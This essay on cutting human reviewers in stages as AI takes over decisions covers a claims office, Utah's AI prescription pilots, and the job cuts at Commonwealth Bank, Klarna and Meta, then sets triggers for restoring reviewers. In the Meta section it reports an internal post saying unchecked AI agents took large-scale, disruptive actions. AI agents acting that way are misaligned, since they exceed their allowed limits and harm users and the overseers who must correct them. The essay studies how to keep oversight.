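In the first stage, the AI decides every file but its decisions have no effect. The forty reviewers work as before, without seeing the AI's decisions, and software compares their decisions with the AI's. If the reviewers are wrong on 5 per cent of files, the AI is wrong on 4 per cent and their errors are unrelated, the reviewers and the AI will disagree on about 100 of the 1,200 files a day. Experts then settle a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which decision was the AI's. They should also check some of the agreements, because both decisions can be wrong.

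This parallel run can't show how reviewers behave once they see the AI's recommendations. The office finds this out in the second stage, when reviewers see the recommendations on flagged files and the AI starts to settle a third of the files it is confident about. The table assumes that flagged files take 20 minutes each and the others about 10.6, and that the office handles 35 appeals and 60 audits a day from the second stage on.

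| Stage | Files the AI settles alone | Files people decide | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel run | 0 | 1,200 | 40, plus experts to settle disagreements |
| 2. A third of the confident files | 340 | 860 | 34 |
| 3. Two thirds | 680 | 520 | 24 |
| 4. All of them | 1,020 | 180 | 14 |

The office should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it has any results, as researchers did in the Swedish breast screening trial. It might require that the AI is wrong on no more than 2 per cent of the files it settles alone, that reviewers catch at least 70 per cent of seeded errors, and that no type of claim is handled worse than it was under the forty reviewers.

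These conditions determine how long a stage has to last. At sixty audits a day, the auditors will check 2,400 files in forty working days. If the AI is wrong on 1.4 per cent of them, the auditors will find about 34 errors, and the confidence interval for the error rate will run from about 1 to 2 per cent, which just meets the first condition. After ten days they would have found about eight errors, and the true rate could still be as high as 2.6 per cent.

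Keeping ten reviewers for another two months costs about £100,000 at £250 a day each. Delay may also harm customers, which is the better argument against going slowly. On the earlier figures, forty people without AI make 60 wrong decisions a day, while AI with reviewers on the flagged files makes 22, so each day of delay could mean 38 more wrong decisions. But the office can avoid many of those errors without dismissing anyone if, during the parallel run, it sends every disagreement to a second reviewer before the letter goes out. This would take about four extra people.

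The office also needs to be able to give the reviewing back to people. Before anyone leaves, it can move reviewers who no longer decide files to audits and appeals, and it can pay some of those who later leave to stay on call. It should keep the old software working and, every few months, have people decide one type of claim for a day to check that the office can still switch back.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

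The US state of Utah is trying a similar schedule. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Nolla did not dismiss any dermatologists to do this, but the pilot is a useful public example of reducing review step by step.

According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians separately review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician checks a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the system passed to a person. Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI 95 per cent of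 the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

The schedule would reveal a common serious harm, but not a rare one.

| Patients so far, none seriously harmed | True rate of serious harm could still be | Chance of seeing no case if the rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing no case if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | about 0.6% | less than 1% | 61% |

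The possible error rate is higher for small groups of patients. If 5 per cent of patients have a skin type that the AI reads badly, the first 500 include only about 25 of them. Even if all 25 prescriptions were right, the AI could be wrong for one in nine such patients.

The 95 per cent agreement test is also too loose with only 100 cases. An AI that physicians would agree with 92 per cent of the time in the long run still has an 18 per cent chance of passing. Some of the agreement may be automation bias if physicians see the AI's prescription before they form a view. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, but the first stage can end after four weeks, so it measures whether physicians approve of the prescriptions before anyone knows whether patients' skin has improved.

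In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test that large can reveal much rarer errors than the first 100 patients can, provided the cases resemble Utah's patients and somebody knew the right answers. It can't show whether patients photograph themselves properly or answer the questions truthfully, which is a good reason to have the live stages too.

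By the third stage, whether the checks find errors depends on how many prescriptions the AI writes. If it writes 1,000 a month and ten are wrong, the sample of 100 will contain one of the ten on average, and in about one month in three it will contain none. That level of checking seems enough for mild acne treated with creams.

Draft legislation that Utah's government posted in November 2026 would define meaningful review as a licensed provider judging each output before it reaches the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time would not count. By that definition, Nolla's second and third stages have no meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement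 with the state, and would let patients sue whoever controls those systems for malpractice. Nolla's contract, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), already forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has a larger first stage than Nolla's. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug category, according to Fortune (2026). If they find no errors in those 250, the error rate for that category is probably below about 1.2 per cent. Finding no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients would mean only that the rate for all patients combined is probably below about 3 per cent.

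In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argues that a physician still approved every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The physician's approval is a good answer for the first phase, but the later phases don't require it. The letter also says that reviewers score each disagreement with the AI for risk. These scores are more informative than the percentage of disagreements, because one dangerous disagreement matters more than five trivial ones.

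According to the letter, clinicians in the second phase review renewals soon after the AI issues them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases. The first account implies ten times as many checks as the second, so an assessor would need the written protocol to know which is right.

Early results look encouraging. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements carried mild risk. The state still removed one drug from the list the AI may renew and arranged for outsiders to validate the company's data. The claims office could respond to a problem the same way, by taking water damage claims away from the AI while letting it keep handling car accident claims.

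### Cuts made before the evidence was in

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had left out relevant considerations, and let the staff keep their jobs.

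Even if the bank was right that it was getting 2,000 fewer calls a week, that would free up only eight people, assuming an agent takes 50 calls a day. The bank could have checked whether it could spare 45 by looking at a month of the call logs and overtime records it already had.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two. But if the assistant took the easier chats, part of that drop came from those chats taking less time anyway.

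In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using its AI assistant, and later said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, though many people retold the episode as the assistant's failure. Klarna seems to have corrected the mix of people and AI, a much smaller reversal than the Commonwealth Bank's.

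Meta's Project OT was far larger. Planning documents described AI taking over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with small groups of "talent-dense" staff overseeing it, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters. Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 per cent, in two waves in May and November 2026. Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave the night before the first, in which Meta laid off about 8,000 people.

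According to internal figures in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 per cent in a year, but changes that reached users as new or better features rose only 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 per cent, and staff spent 70 per cent more time dealing with them.

These figures are less bad than they first look. With 3.2 times as many code changes and 1.4 times as many major incidents, incidents per change fell by more than half, if the two figures cover the same systems. Infrastructure work also doesn't always produce a feature, at least not in the same year. But the total number of incidents affects users, and it grew slightly faster than the number of features. The clearest warning was an internal post in April, which described unchecked agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions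 that humans are unlikely to execute". If agents make new kinds of mistake, a count of the old kinds will understate the problem.

Meta replied that the 60 per cent figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams, and that it had never planned to cut 60 per cent of the company or assumed it would carry out every scenario. It declined to comment on the internal data. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. The data may have persuaded him, but that is only a plausible guess.

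Meta planned its layoffs in two stages and cancelled the second, which is the kind of decision that stages are meant to allow. But there seems to have been no test before the first. Infrastructure teams had reported reliability problems in March and the warning about the agents came in April, but Meta went ahead with the May layoffs. In July Zuckerberg conceded that agents had not improved as fast as he had expected, though he still expected benefits within three to six months. Stronger models have come out since, so Meta's figures may reflect bad timing more than what agents can do now.

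### What carries over to expert review

The Commonwealth Bank and Klarna cut customer service, where failure is easy to notice. Customers the bot doesn't help call again or complain, and within weeks a manager can see the increase in call volumes. If a claims AI wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may never learn of the mistake, and the office's queue gets shorter. TikTok and Meta face the same problem with harmful posts that nobody reports. An office that cuts expert reviewers therefore has to look for errors through audits and seeded errors rather than wait for complaints.

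Reversing cuts to reviewers is also slower. A bank can train a call agent in weeks, but the claims office needs three years to train someone to judge sinking foundations. Ford could hire experienced engineers because other people had kept their skills up. The longer it takes to replace a reviewer, the more evidence an organisation should want before letting her go.

Staff knowledge matters here as it did at the bank, where the people answering phones knew that calls were rising while management was announcing the opposite. Reviewers will usually be the first to notice that the flagged files have become harder or that the AI keeps misreading one kind of invoice. They also have an interest in keeping their jobs, so the office should check their reports against its logs, as the bank could have done with the union's complaint.

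### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Widely quoted figures suggest that employers often regret these cuts. The research firm Forrester reports that 55 per cent of employers regret laying off workers for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). It also expects companies to quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, often by hiring offshore or at much lower pay. Neither figure measures the share of cuts that failed, because the first describes what employers said and the second is a forecast.

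Regret can also mean several things. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed senior decision-makers in 2025 and got the same percentage from a narrower question. Among the 39 per cent who had made people redundant because of AI, 55 per cent admitted making wrong decisions about those redundancies. A manager who dismissed the wrong ten people might say yes and still think ten was the right number. Neither figure measures the quality of work before and after the cut.

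Gartner forecasts that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire by 2027. But only 20 per cent of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount because of AI. If that share held and the forecast came true, about one in ten customer service departments would have cut staff and then rehired.

Surveys of hiring managers need similar care. Suppose 32 per cent of them say they have refilled a job they cut because of AI. This figure counts managers rather than jobs, so someone who cut twenty jobs and refilled one counts as much as someone who refilled all twenty. Readers also need to know whether the 32 per cent is a share of all managers or only of those who made cuts. Employers often refill jobs they cut for other reasons too, so the figure means little without the refill rate for ordinary layoffs.

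News coverage also makes reversals look more common than they are, because a company that reverses a cut makes a better story than one that doesn't. For example, if 1,000 companies cut staff because of AI, 100 of them might later reverse the cuts. If journalists cover 50 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, then 50 of the 60 companies in the news, or 83 per cent, will have reversed their cuts, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000.

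Surveys can also undercount bad cuts, and this bias is at least as important for expert review. A company reverses a cut only when somebody notices the damage. If the remaining reviewers miss most of the AI's errors and nobody audits the decisions, the company will see no damage and will report that the cut went well.

### Signs that should bring reviewers back

An office should decide before cutting staff which results will make it restore reviewers, because after a cut its managers have a reason to explain away bad results. The table gives possible triggers for the claims office once it has 14 reviewers, assuming they normally catch 80 per cent of seeded errors.

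| Sign | Normal level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Growing queue | Fewer than 50 flagged files waiting at the end of the day | More than 180 waiting for five days in a row, or reviews averaging under 15 minutes |
| Falling catch rate | About 48 of 60 seeded errors | 40 or fewer |
| Rising appeal reversals | About 21% of appeals succeed | 30% or more in a week |
| Incidents found by outsiders | None | One serious error of a kind the audits had missed |

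The first trigger includes time per review because reviewers can keep the queue short by rushing. A storm could also set off this trigger, and then the office needs temporary help rather than a permanent change.

The catch-rate trigger has to allow for luck. A team that still catches 80 per cent of errors has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching 40 or fewer out of 60 seeded errors. If its true rate has fallen to 60 per cent, the chance is almost 90 per cent. At one seeded error a day, the office would need three months to reach 60, so it should seed errors more often after an update to the AI or another staff cut.

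Appeals reveal a problem sooner. With 35 appeals a day, the share that succeed will rarely jump from 21 to 30 per cent in a week by chance. If the AI's wrongful refusals doubled, the share would rise to about 36 per cent. The office should also track the number of successful appeals, because a surge in appeals with no merit could hold the percentage down even as more customers were wrongly refused.

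A single incident can be enough reason to return decisions to people when an outsider finds it, because it shows that the office's own checks missed something. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page. In the claims office, the outsider might be a journalist who finds thirty customers with the same wrongly refused claim. One such case justifies having people decide that type of claim until someone has found the cause, even though it doesn't show that the whole system is failing.

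Each trigger should have a planned response, starting with the smallest one likely to work. Moving 100 water damage claims a day from the AI back to people takes about four more reviewers, so the office should be able to call on at least four within days. If errors turn up across several types of claim, it should go back a whole stage, from 14 reviewers to 24. New or returning reviewers should pass a test without the AI's help before they start. Otherwise the office may restore the headcount, perhaps with cheaper staff elsewhere as Forrester expects, but not the ability to catch errors.

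Someone also needs the authority to act, and it shouldn't be the manager whose bonus depends on the savings. Nolla needs written approval from the state before each reduction in review. Most employers have no outside authority like this, but they can give the decision to internal audit and make restoring reviewers the default. If a trigger is met, people take the files back unless a named executive signs a statement explaining why they shouldn't.
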